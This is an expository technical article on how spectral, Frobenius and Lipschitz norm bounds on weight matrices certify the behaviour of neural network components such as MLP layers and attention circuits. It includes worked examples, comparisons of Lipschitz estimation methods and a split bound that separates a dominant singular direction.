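# Norm and Singular-Value Bounds on Weight Matrices for Certifying Neural Network Components

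## Weight matrices, norms and certificates

A norm bound is an upper limit on how large the output of some part of a neural network can be, computed from the network's weights alone. A network is a chain of layers, and most of the arithmetic in a layer consists of multiplying an input vector x (a list of numbers) by a weight matrix W (a table of numbers) to get an output vector Wx. The entries of W are fixed after training, so many questions about what the layer can do become questions in linear algebra. A norm is a number that measures the size of a vector or a matrix. Here the norm of a vector x is its ordinary length, written ‖x‖, and several norms of W limit how long Wx can be for any given x.

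People usually learn how a network behaves by testing it on samples. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), gives the standard terms for describing what such tests can establish. The true risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the m inputs sampled. Statistical theory limits the gap between them, but only with a chosen probability and only if the sample comes from the distribution in question. Ten thousand passed tests are therefore good evidence about typical inputs but very weak evidence about an input that an adversary has searched for. A norm bound doesn't depend on a sample. If ‖Wx‖ ≤ 5‖x‖ follows from the weights, it holds even for inputs that nobody has tried. The drawback is that the bound is pessimistic, since it describes the worst case that the mathematics fails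 to rule out, and the network may never come near it.

The bounds below apply mostly to components. A component is a weight matrix, an MLP layer, or an attention circuit made of several matrices, considered separately from the rest of the network. The last two are explained below.

### One matrix, worked through

A linear algebra course on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the example of a matrix A with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3). It sends the input (x₁, x₂) to the output (4x₁ + 4x₂, −3x₁ + 3x₂).

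The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called a singular value. It multiplies the input's component along v by σ and puts the result along u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The singular values are listed in descending order, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Every matrix has an SVD, as Driscoll and Braun point out in *Singular value decomposition*. Its singular values are unique, but the directions are not, because flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the piece unchanged.

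The singular values of A are the square roots of 32 and 18, the eigenvalues of AᵀA, so they are 4√2 ≈ 5.66 and 3√2 ≈ 4.24. The first piece is the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (0, 0), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (−3, 3). A maps an input of length 1 in the direction (1, 1) to an output of length 5.66, and one in the direction (1, −1) to an output of length 4.24. For every other input of length 1, the output length is between these two values.

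The spectral norm, ‖A‖, is the largest singular value, here 5.66. It is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, which gives the first of the basic inequalities:

‖Ax‖ ≤ ‖A‖ · ‖x‖.

The vector x is a sum of parts along the input directions, which are at right angles to each other. The matrix multiplies the length of each part by at most σ₁, and the output directions are also at right angles. By the Pythagorean theorem, the length of x therefore grows by at most a factor of σ₁.

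The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which for A is √(16 + 16 + 9 + 9) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values, √(32 + 18). Since that sum includes σ₁², the spectral norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm. The two norms are equal only when the matrix has rank one or is zero. People still use the Frobenius norm because it can be computed in one pass over the entries, while finding σ₁ with certainty takes more work.

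When a network compares its outputs with each other, the row difference is more useful than either norm. It is the largest gap between two entries in the same row of a matrix. In A the first row has a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 6, so the row difference is 6. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) shows that the row difference is at most √2 times the spectral norm. The vector with 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere has length √2. Multiplying a matrix M by it gives a vector containing entry i minus entry j for each row of M. That vector has length at most √2 · ‖M‖, and no entry can exceed the vector's length, so the bound holds for every i and j.

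For A this gives 8, but the true value is 6. The bound is too large because the stronger piece of A has constant rows, so it adds nothing to the row difference, but it sets the spectral norm. A matrix with only constant rows could have a very large spectral norm and a row difference of zero. Subtracting the stronger piece from A leaves the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−3, 3), which has spectral norm 4.24, and the same argument then gives exactly 6.

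The two pieces of A are similar in strength, since its singular-value ratio (the largest singular value divided by the second largest) is only 4/3. When this ratio is large, the first piece is a dominant direction, meaning a rank-one piece much larger than the rest of the matrix.

The last definition covers functions that are not matrices. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖

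for every pair of inputs u and v, so that K limits how much the output can change per unit change of input. For a layer that computes Wx + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias, b cancels in the subtraction and the smallest valid K is the spectral norm of W. For A it is again 5.66. The definition also covers the nonlinear step that follows the multiplication in most layers. The commonest such step is ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero, and Luo and colleagues list its Lipschitz constant as 1. Following A with ReLU therefore leaves the bound at 5.66.

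Lipschitz bounds multiply along a chain. If the first function stretches differences by at most K₁ and the next by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁K₂. For matrices this becomes

‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A‖,

and for a whole feedforward network with ReLU between its layers it becomes the norm product bound, the product of all the layers' spectral norms. Applying A twice shows what can go wrong. The matrix A² has rows (4, 28) and (−21, −3) and a spectral norm of about 29.5, while the product bound gives 5.66² = 32, some 9 percent too high, because the direction in which A's strongest output emerges is not the one that A stretches most the second time. Frobenius norms obey the same inequality, and multiplying them here gives 50. Nine percent is nothing to worry about in two steps of a toy example. Real chains are longer and their matrices much bigger.

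### Certificates: cost and tightness

A certificate is a computation on the weights whose result provably bounds a component's or network's behaviour over all inputs in a stated set. Gross and colleagues split it into a program C, which reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument Q, made once, that this number is no higher than the network's true average score for any weights of the right shape. Running C on a particular trained network therefore proves a lower bound on that network's average score. Q is short compared with the list of weights, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the length of the run of C.

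The test case is a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) that receives four integers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The certificate is a lower bound b on accuracy across all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so it need not guarantee that every answer is right.

Compute and tightness measure how good such a certificate is. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to run C, and how that number grows with the size of the model and its inputs. Tightness is the bound divided by the true value. For example, if a network is right 99.9 percent of the time and its certified accuracy is 0.5, the tightness is about one half.

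A bound can be exact, or its proof can take almost no computation, if one gives up on the other. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs certifies its exact accuracy, which averaged 0.9992 over 151 trained models. This took around 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations for a model whose largest matrices are 64 by 32. Each further integer in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64, and Gross and colleagues stopped at four because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case. At the opposite extreme, one can prove that accuracy is at least zero without looking at the weights.

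A bound of that sort is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too weak to exclude anything. Many certificates that do use the weights, even with extensive calculations, still give a certified accuracy near zero. Bounds on errors can also be vacuous. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) approximates part of a network by a formula and counts a bound on the relative error as non-vacuous only if it is strictly less than 1. A bound of 1 or more allows an error as large as the quantity being approximated, so the formula could be entirely wrong.

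The interesting certificates lie between these extremes. The program computes some parts of the network exactly. For the rest, it assumes the worst values it cannot exclude, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. (In ordinary interpretability work, an ablation replaces part of a network with zeros or averages to see whether that part matters.) Norms bound how bad these worst values can be, and they take little computation. How much they loosen the certificate depends on how much of the network the program uses them to bound.

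Whether a certificate is useful also depends on how many layers the error passes through. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a certificate for networks in which a crosscoder, a learned dictionary shared across layers, has rewritten the internal activity as a combination of simpler features. The error bound after each layer is the previous bound times that layer's Lipschitz constant, plus any new error the layer introduces. These bounds are non-vacuous for a given MLP layer but vacuous for the full model.

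### Why linear time is the target

For an MLP layer with d_mlp neurons, input and output vectors of length d_model, and n possible inputs, checking every input takes on the order of n × d_mlp × d_model operations. Yip and colleagues aim for d_mlp × d_model + n, where n is added rather than multiplied. Their networks add two numbers modulo 59, so n is 59² = 3,481, and the saving is already considerable. For anything resembling language, where n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the saving determines whether the computation can finish.

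The first term, d_mlp × d_model, is proportional to the number of weights. Linear time here means computing time proportional to that number, without running the component on every input. Yip and colleagues call this the "information-theoretic limit". The reasoning is that computing a certificate requires reading each weight at least once. If a program skipped a weight, changing that weight to a million would leave the bound the same, and the bound would then generally be false.

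Linear time is a demanding standard because it rules out multiplying two weight matrices together. A 64-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-64 matrix hold 4,096 weights between them, but computing their product with the standard algorithm takes 131,072 multiplications. A linear-time certificate for a chain of matrices therefore has to work from the separate factors, which is why the product inequality matters so much despite its looseness.

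A second motive has more to do with understanding than with saving computation. Both groups treat the amount of computation needed to check a bound as a measure of how well someone has understood the network. On this view, an explanation that requires running the component on every input has compressed nothing, and Yip and colleagues say it provides "zero understanding" of how the MLP works inside. Certificates that take little computation are useful even to someone who rejects this measure of understanding, because checking every input, though it gives the best certificate available, is almost never feasible.

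### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or, in the small models above, integers. An embedding matrix E turns each token into a vector, and later layers add their outputs to that vector. An attention head moves information between positions in the sequence. Gross and colleagues divide a one-layer, single-head model into separate paths, each a product of matrices, following Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

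The first path determines which tokens the head attends to. A query matrix Q and a key matrix K turn token vectors into scores, one for each pair of positions. Ignoring position, the query-key matrix E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ contains all possible scores, where E is the embedding matrix. Each row corresponds to the attending token, and each column to a token it might attend to. The softmax function then turns a row's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Adding the same constant to every score in the row leaves the weights unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between scores, which the row difference measures.

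The value-output path determines what the head passes on. It is the product of the embedding E, a value matrix V, an output matrix O and an unembedding matrix U, which converts vectors into logits, the final scores for each possible answer. Each row of the product lists what full attention to one token would add to every logit. A direct path, E U, also runs from the last token to the logits, bypassing the head. The model's answer is the token with the largest logit, so here too the outcome depends on gaps, and the model is correct when the right answer's logit exceeds all the others.

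Luo and colleagues report that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over arbitrary inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input vectors. A Lipschitz certificate for attention must therefore specify which inputs it covers. This is easy with a fixed vocabulary and sequence length, because the set of possible inputs is finite.

The other main component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector x by a matrix W_in, applies ReLU, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out, giving W_out ReLU(W_in x). Each number between the two multiplications is a neuron. Because ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, the product ‖W_out‖ · ‖W_in‖ is a Lipschitz bound for the whole layer. Transformers also add the layer's output back to its input, which raises the bound by at most 1.

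ReLU changes the structure a certificate can use. Yip and colleagues compare a chain of k square matrices, each m by m, with and without ReLU between them. Without ReLU, the chain reduces to a single matrix of m² numbers regardless of k, whereas with ReLU all km² numbers still matter. The query-key matrix is a plain product, so one can multiply it out and take the SVD of the result. An MLP has no such single matrix to decompose.

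## Mathematical results: what a norm bound guarantees and where it loses precision

For a single matrix W, the spectral bound is exact when the allowed inputs are the ball of all vectors of length at most r and the quantity to bound is the length of the output. The bound is then r‖W‖. The input r·v₁, where v₁ is the first input direction of the SVD, gives an output of length exactly rσ₁ = r‖W‖, so no smaller bound holds. If a norm bound is far above anything the network does, then either the inputs do not fill a ball, something other than the output's length matters, or the component contains more than one matrix.

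### Looseness in small examples

The matrix diag(10, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, so its spectral norm is 10. Suppose the inputs that actually occur have length 1 and a first coordinate no larger than 0.1. The longest possible output is then √(100 × 0.01 + 0.99) ≈ 1.41, and the bound is seven times too large. More generally, if no input of length 1 has a component larger than c along v₁, the output length is at most

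√(c²σ₁² + (1 − c²)σ₂²).

Using this in a certificate requires proving the value of c. That is easy at the first layer of a model with a fixed vocabulary, where one can compare each token's vector with v₁. It is much harder in deeper layers, where the inputs are the outputs of earlier layers.

As with the row difference, a bound on the length of the output can greatly overestimate the difference between two outputs. Take the matrix with rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose outputs are 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂. Its spectral norm is 10√2 ≈ 14.1. If the outputs are logits, the gap between them is 2x₂, which is at most 2 for an input of length 1. The spectral norm gives a bound of √2 × 14.1 = 20 because it is determined by x₁, which changes both logits equally and leaves the gap unchanged. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues,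 2019) proves that a classifier's answer cannot change within distance ε of an input if the Lipschitz bound is at most the gap between the top two logits divided by ε√2. With a gap of 1, this rule certifies a distance of 0.05 for the matrix above, but closing the gap actually takes a change of 0.5.

Activation functions can make the norm product bound loose even when the weight matrices are perfectly aligned. For example, suppose a network takes a single number x and returns ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Its first matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, −1), each with norm √2, so the bound is 2. The network's output equals x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Without ReLU, the same matrices would compute 2x and the bound would be exact. The bound is too large here because it counts the contribution of both neurons, while ReLU switches one of them off for every nonzero input.

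The remaining cause of lost precision is adding worst cases that no single input can produce together. If one component of a transformer contributes 3x₁ to a logit and another contributes 4x₂, their separate maxima over inputs of length 1 are 3 and 4, which sum to 7. The first maximum requires the input (1, 0) and the second requires (0, 1). The largest total for any single input is 5, at (0.6, 0.8). The overestimate is much worse when contributions oppose each other. For example, the separate maxima of 5x₁ and −4x₁ sum to 9, but their total is x₁, which never exceeds 1.

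### Misalignment in chains

Separate worst cases also explain most of the looseness of the norm product bound. For ‖BA‖ to equal ‖B‖ · ‖A‖, there must be an input that A stretches as much as it can and whose output B also stretches as much as it can. Equality therefore holds exactly when a top output direction of A is also, up to sign, a top input direction of B. (A matrix has several top directions if its largest singular value is repeated.)

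In the product diag(10, 1) · diag(1, 10), the right-hand matrix acts first and stretches the second coordinate, and the left-hand matrix then stretches the first. The product multiplies every vector by 10, so its norm is 10, while the norm product bound is 100 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 101. Repeating the pair k times gives a true norm of 10ᵏ and a norm product bound of 100ᵏ.

If both matrices have a strongly dominant direction, the true norm of BA is roughly ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between A's first output direction and B's first input direction. Two unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d in absolute value. Unless training has aligned the two directions, the product bound ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ would then be about 8 times too large at width 64 and 64 times too large at width 4,096.

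### How noise compounds

Matrices without a dominant direction have the same problem. An n-by-n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1/n, a standard model of noise, preserves the squared length of any fixed vector on average. When n is large, however, its spectral norm is close to 2, meaning that it stretches some vector to about twice its length.

*Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) gives a limiting formula for the product of L such matrices. The largest squared singular value is

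(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

For L = 1 this is 4, and its square root is the norm, 2. For L = 4 it is 3125/256 ≈ 12.2, so the product has a norm of about 3.5, while multiplying the four separate norms gives 16.

| Matrices in the chain | Norm product bound | Norm of the product | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 | 190 times |
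| 20 | 1,048,576 | 7.5 | 140,000 times |

For a long chain of L matrices, the squared norm is approximately eL, so the true norm grows like √L, while the bound doubles with every matrix. The formula describes the limit of very wide matrices. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2014), in *Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values*, study the version with complex entries, which has the same limit, and find that the largest squared singular value, suitably scaled, differs from that limit by order n^(−2/3).

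The product bound can be exact even for random matrices. A random orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector, and the bound is exact for a product of such matrices at any depth. The bound is loose for Gaussian matrices because each one stretches some directions much more than others, and the directions one matrix stretches most are unrelated to those the next stretches most.

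Frobenius norms give a much looser bound for random matrices because they grow with width. An n × n Gaussian matrix of this kind has entries of variance 1/n, so its Frobenius norm is about √n, and the product of four such norms is about n². This bound is about 4,096 at width 64 and about a million at width 1,024. At both widths, the product of the spectral norms is about 16 and the true norm is about 3.5.

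Some certificates separate a dominant direction from the remainder. If the remainder looks like noise, a bound that multiplies norms overestimates the remainder's size at each multiplication, as Gross and colleagues found in a trained attention circuit.

### Putting alignment back into the bound

For a chain of plain matrices the remedy is obvious, if not cheap: multiply them and take the norm of the result. With ReLU between the layers, there is no single product to take. Near a typical input, the network acts like the matrix

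W_m D_{m−1} W_{m−1} … D₁ W₁,

where each D is diagonal, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that this matrix reaches over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time avoids growing explosively with the size of the network.

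Taking the maximum over every on/off pattern, including patterns that no input produces, gives an upper bound. But Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the number of patterns is 2 to the power of the number of neurons, which is about 10¹⁸ for sixty neurons. The problem becomes easier when the inputs stay close to one point. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that for small enough neighborhoods, the local constant can be computed to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. For bounds that cover all inputs, researchers have looked for compromises between the norm product and the full search over patterns.

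We can compare them on a small network that has a ReLU between the two diagonal matrices above and returns 10·ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(10x₂). Its true Lipschitz constant is 10, but the norm product bound is still 100.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, start from the identity ReLU(t) = ½t + ½|t|. The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together, with whatever cancellation that brings. The second half is only known to have Lipschitz constant 1, so the chain has to be cut there and the norms of the two parts multiplied. Expanding every ReLU this way gives an average over all the ways of cutting the chain. For three matrices, the bound is

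¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

This bound always lies between the norm of the full product and the product of the norms. In the test case it is ½(10 + 100) = 55. For the four Gaussian matrices it is about 8.7, compared with 16 for the norm product. In long Gaussian chains it still grows exponentially, but by a factor of about 1.6 per matrix, compared with 2 for the norm product. Combettes and Pesquet also drew 1,000 small random three-layer networks. The bound averaged 67 percent of the norm product, and the norm of the full product averaged 37 percent of it.

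The number of terms doubles with each extra layer, but Combettes and Pesquet give a recursion that needs only the norms of products of consecutive matrices, which is 55 norms for ten matrices. The recursion still has to multiply weight matrices, so it does not run in linear time. Fazlyab and colleagues criticize the method for taking time exponential in depth, which seems too harsh for this version of the bound. Combettes and Pesquet's sharper version, which searches over activation patterns, is the one that unavoidably takes exponential time.

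SeqLip, the method of Scaman and Virmaux, still searches over patterns, but one activation layer at a time. It takes the SVD of each weight matrix and splits the singular values of every inner matrix into two square-root factors, one for the activation layer on each side. Each activation layer then sits between two known matrices. For each layer, SeqLip finds the pattern that maximizes the norm of the resulting product, then multiplies these maximum norms together. The test case has only one activation layer, so the splitting loses no precision and SeqLip gives exactly 10.

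How much the norm product bound can be tightened depends on the matrices' dominant directions. When each matrix is nearly rank one, each activation layer multiplies the bound by the best alignment that any on/off pattern can create between the output direction u of one matrix and the input direction v of the next. Without ReLU, the alignment of two random directions is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ, which nearly cancel in high dimensions. A ReLU layer can switch off the neurons where the product is negative, so the best alignment tends to 1/π ≈ 0.32 as the layer widens. The bound therefore tightens less than it would without ReLU, but for a network with five weight matrices and four activation layers, it would still shrink by a factor of π⁴, or about 100.

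That figure is an ideal. Let r and r′ be the second singular value divided by the first for the two neighboring matrices. Scaman and Virmaux prove that the factor for each activation layer is at most

√((1 − r − r′)a² + r + r′ + rr′).

With random directions and a singular-value ratio of 100 in both matrices, this value is 0.35. With a ratio of 10 it is 0.54, and below about 2.5 it exceeds 1, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. On AlexNet, a large trained image classifier, the estimated gain was about sixfold.

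Searching all the patterns of one layer is practical up to about 20 neurons, or a million patterns. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent to approach the maximum, and for very wide ones they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Where they could check the answer, the error was at most 1 percent. But a search that stops short of the maximum underestimates it, and Fazlyab and colleagues note that the result may therefore fall below the true Lipschitz constant. Although the estimate is good, it cannot serve as a certificate.

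LipSDP (Fazlyab et al.) gives a certificate without searching over activation patterns. For two inputs, let Δz be the difference in what a neuron receives and Δh the difference in what it returns. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δz, which implies Δh(Δz − Δh) ≥ 0. LipSDP uses this inequality, while the norm product bound uses only the weaker fact that |Δh| ≤ |Δz|, which would also hold for a neuron that reversed the sign of the change.

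LipSDP assigns a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each neuron and looks for the smallest ρ such that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all values of Δx and Δh, where Δf is the difference between the network's outputs. The right-hand side is never negative, so √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. In the test case, the multipliers 100 and 1 with ρ = 100 make the left side minus the right side equal to 100(Δx₁ − Δh₁)² + (10Δx₂ − Δh₂)². This cannot be negative, and the bound is 10. For a general network, finding the best multipliers is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign.

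The number of unknowns determines the computing time. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron. LipSDP-Layer is faster because it has one per layer, but this raises the bound in the test case to 50.5. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which has multipliers for pairs of neurons, as the most accurate variant. Wang and Manchester (2023) report in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that later work found a counterexample and an error in the proof, so numbers from that variant are not certificates.

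For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues reached 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting the network into five-layer blocks and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which reintroduces the looseness of the product bound at every split. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by replacing the one large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy.

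Choosing the multipliers by formula also avoids the optimization. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that one particular choice gives the norm product bound. A better choice, ECLipsE-Fast, sets the multipliers layer by layer, each depending on the earlier layers, and needs about one norm computation per layer. Syed and Hu's variant ECLipsE-GC gives every neuron its own multiplier, using sums of absolute values along matrix rows. Neither variant is always better than the other.

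| Bound | Value in the test case (true constant 10) | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 100 | one norm per matrix |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 70.9 | about one norm per layer, in order |
| Combettes–Pesquet | 55 | norms of all products of consecutive matrices |
| LipSDP-Layer | 50.5 | semidefinite program, one multiplier per layer |
| ECLipsE-GC | 10 | row sums for each layer, in order |
| SeqLip | 10 | search over patterns, one activation layer at a time |
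| LipSDP-Neuron | 10 | semidefinite program, one multiplier per neuron |

The test case flatters the methods that treat neurons individually, since each of its neurons handles one coordinate and never interacts with the other.

Changing the norm gives a bound that takes less computation. Pintore and Després measure vectors by their largest entry, replace every weight by its absolute value, and take the norm of the product of the resulting matrices. This bound is valid for any pattern of active neurons, and in this norm it never exceeds the norm product. It can be computed in linear time by multiplying a vector of ones by each matrix in turn and taking the largest entry of the result. In the test case, the bound is 10. For random matrices, it barely improves on the norm product, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative entries. For four Gaussian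 matrices of width 64, it is at least about 1,660.

None of these methods helps with the network that returned ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x): they all give 2, while the true constant is 1. They use only the weight matrices, so their bounds must hold for all biases. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons leaves the matrices unchanged, but both neurons are then on when x is near zero, and the network computes 2x there. The bounds must therefore be at least 2.

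The same example is a reason to be careful with the norm of the full matrix product, which is often used as a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. Fazlyab and colleagues use it this way, and conclude that their LipSDP bounds are nearly exact because they are close to it. But the norm of the product is guaranteed to be a lower bound only if some input activates every neuron at once. Without such an input, the true constant may be smaller than this norm, and lowering the upper bound any further would require information about the biases or the allowed inputs.

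## Mathematical results: separating a dominant direction from the remainder

Information about the allowed inputs is easiest to use when the weight matrix has a dominant direction. Most of the output then depends on a single number, the input's component along that direction. If the range of this number is known, a certificate can compute the large part of the output directly and use a norm bound only for the remainder.

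### The split bound

Let σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ stand for the strongest piece of the SVD of W. Subtracting it from W leaves the remainder R:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + R.

For an input x, let the overlap a be its component along v₁. The output is then

Wx = σ₁a · u₁ + Rx.

Suppose a certificate has to compare output i with output j, and let d be entry i of u₁ minus entry j. The gap between the two outputs is σ₁ad plus the gap between the same two entries of Rx. The vector Rx has length at most ‖R‖ · ‖x‖, and two entries of a vector differ by at most √2 times its length. The gap between the outputs therefore satisfies

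σ₁ad − √2 ‖R‖ ‖x‖ ≤ gap ≤ σ₁ad + √2 ‖R‖ ‖x‖.

This is the split bound, which Gross and colleagues use in this form to compare attention scores. The generic norm bound treats all of W the way the split bound treats R, and gives an interval from −√2 ‖W‖ ‖x‖ to √2 ‖W‖ ‖x‖. Because that interval is centered on zero, it cannot show which of two outputs is larger. The split bound's interval is centered on σ₁ad, so it may lie entirely on one side of zero.

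The split does not lower the maximum output length, because W still sends the unit vector v₁ to a vector of length σ₁, however small R is. Adding the norms of the two parts gives σ₁ + ‖R‖, which is slightly worse than the original bound of σ₁. The split helps only when we know more about the dominant part's effect than its size, such as its sign, its range, or how it ranks the outputs.

### A worked example

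Suppose the largest singular value is 100 and the norm of the remainder is 1. The allowed inputs have length at most 1 and an overlap between 0.4 and 0.6. The two outputs being compared have coefficients 0.5 and 0.4 along u₁, so d is 0.1.

The dominant part's contribution to the gap is 100 × a × 0.1 = 10a, which is between 4 and 6. The remainder can change this by at most √2 ≈ 1.41 in either direction. The gap is between about 2.6 and 7.4, so the first output is larger for every allowed input. The generic bound on the gap for the same matrix is ±141.

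We can narrow the interval further because R maps the part of the input along v₁ to zero. The SVD assigns that part to the dominant piece, so R acts only on the rest of the input. For an input of length 1, the rest has length √(1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.92 when the overlap is 0.4, and 0.8 when the overlap is 0.6. This gives an interval from 2.7 to 7.1.

If the overlap is unrestricted, it can range from −1 to 1, so the dominant part contributes between −10 and 10 and the certified gap runs from −11.4 to 11.4. This interval doesn't determine the gap's sign, because reversing the input reverses the gap. It is still 12 times narrower than the generic interval, because the dominant direction changes both outputs by almost the same amount and the split bound accounts for this. Proving that the overlap is always above 0.142 is enough to determine the sign.

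The narrower interval is useful for robustness even without the sign. Fazlyab and colleagues prove a margin rule that *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) builds into the training of classifiers. With a Lipschitz bound of 100 and a gap of 1 between the two logits, this rule certifies that no change up to length 0.007 alters the predicted class. The split bound shows that a change of length c shifts the gap by at most 11.4c, which raises the certified length to 0.088 for the same gap.

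### How small the remainder can be

The Eckart-Young theorem gives the smallest possible remainder at each rank. Among all matrices B of rank at most k, the sum of the k strongest pieces of the SVD is the closest to W in spectral norm, and the distance is the next singular value:

min ‖W − B‖ = σₖ₊₁.

The same choice is best in the Frobenius norm, where the distance is the square root of σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + …. According to *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015), Eckart and Young proposed the theorem for the Frobenius norm in 1936, and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that stays the same when the inputs and outputs are rotated.

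*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives a full proof for the spectral norm. If W takes inputs with n entries, a matrix B of rank k sends a subspace of dimension at least n − k to zero. The input directions v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span a subspace of dimension k + 1. The two dimensions add up to more than n, so the subspaces share some vector z of length 1. Since Bz is zero, (W − B)z equals Wz. That vector has length at least σₖ₊₁, because z is a combination of directions that W stretches by at least that factor. The spectral norm of W − B is therefore at least σₖ₊₁.

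By the theorem, any rank-k explanation of a matrix, however good, leaves a remainder with a spectral norm of at least σₖ₊₁. How much the split can gain depends on how quickly the singular values fall, as four 1,000-by-1,000 matrices illustrate.

| Singular values | Norm of W | After removing 1 direction | After removing 10 | After removing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, then all 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
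| 100, 50, 33.3, … (100/k) | 100 | 50 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian noise, entries of variance 1/1,000 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.61 |
| Orthogonal matrix, all 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a flat spectrum, removing a few directions barely reduces the remainder's norm. In the Gaussian matrix, a certificate would have to compute the effects of 100 directions exactly to reduce that norm by a fifth. In the orthogonal matrix, removing even 999 directions would leave it unchanged. The singular-value ratio can also understate the benefit of removing directions. A matrix with singular values 100, 99 and 1 for all the rest has a ratio close to 1, yet removing two directions leaves a remainder of norm 1. The certificate then needs a range for the overlap with each of those two directions.

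*Singular Value Decomposition: A Geometric Rediscovery* (2026) points out that the SVD is optimal only for particular measures of error. The row difference is not one of them. For the matrix used earlier, with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3), removing the stronger piece, the optimal choice under the theorem, leaves the rows (0, 0) and (−3, 3), with a row difference of 6. The weaker piece contains all the differences between entries in the same row, so removing it instead leaves a row difference of zero, although the spectral norm of the remainder is larger, 5.66 instead of 4.24.

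*When big data actually are low-rank* (2024) notes that choosing the low-rank piece that minimizes the largest entry of the remainder is NP-hard, even at rank one. In practice the SVD is a sensible first choice, and a certificate doesn't need the best piece to be valid.

### Wrong directions still give true bounds

Nothing in the argument for the split bound requires the rank-one piece to come from the SVD. For any matrix P of the right shape,

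W = P + (W − P),

and the certificate bounds the norm of W − P using the actual weights. P can come from a researcher's hypothesis about what a circuit does, or from a guess. A bad choice leaves a large remainder and makes the interval wider, but the true value still lies inside it.

Suppose someone finds the right directions in the worked example but estimates the strength as 90 instead of 100. The remainder then contains a leftover component of strength 10, so its norm is 10. The identified part contributes between 3.6 and 5.4 and the remainder between −14.1 and 14.1, so the certified gap runs from −10.5 to 19.5. This range is correct, but it includes zero, so it no longer shows which output is larger. Small errors in direction also matter, because an input direction one degree away from v₁ misses a component of strength 100 · sin 1° ≈ 1.7, which is more than the norm of the original remainder.

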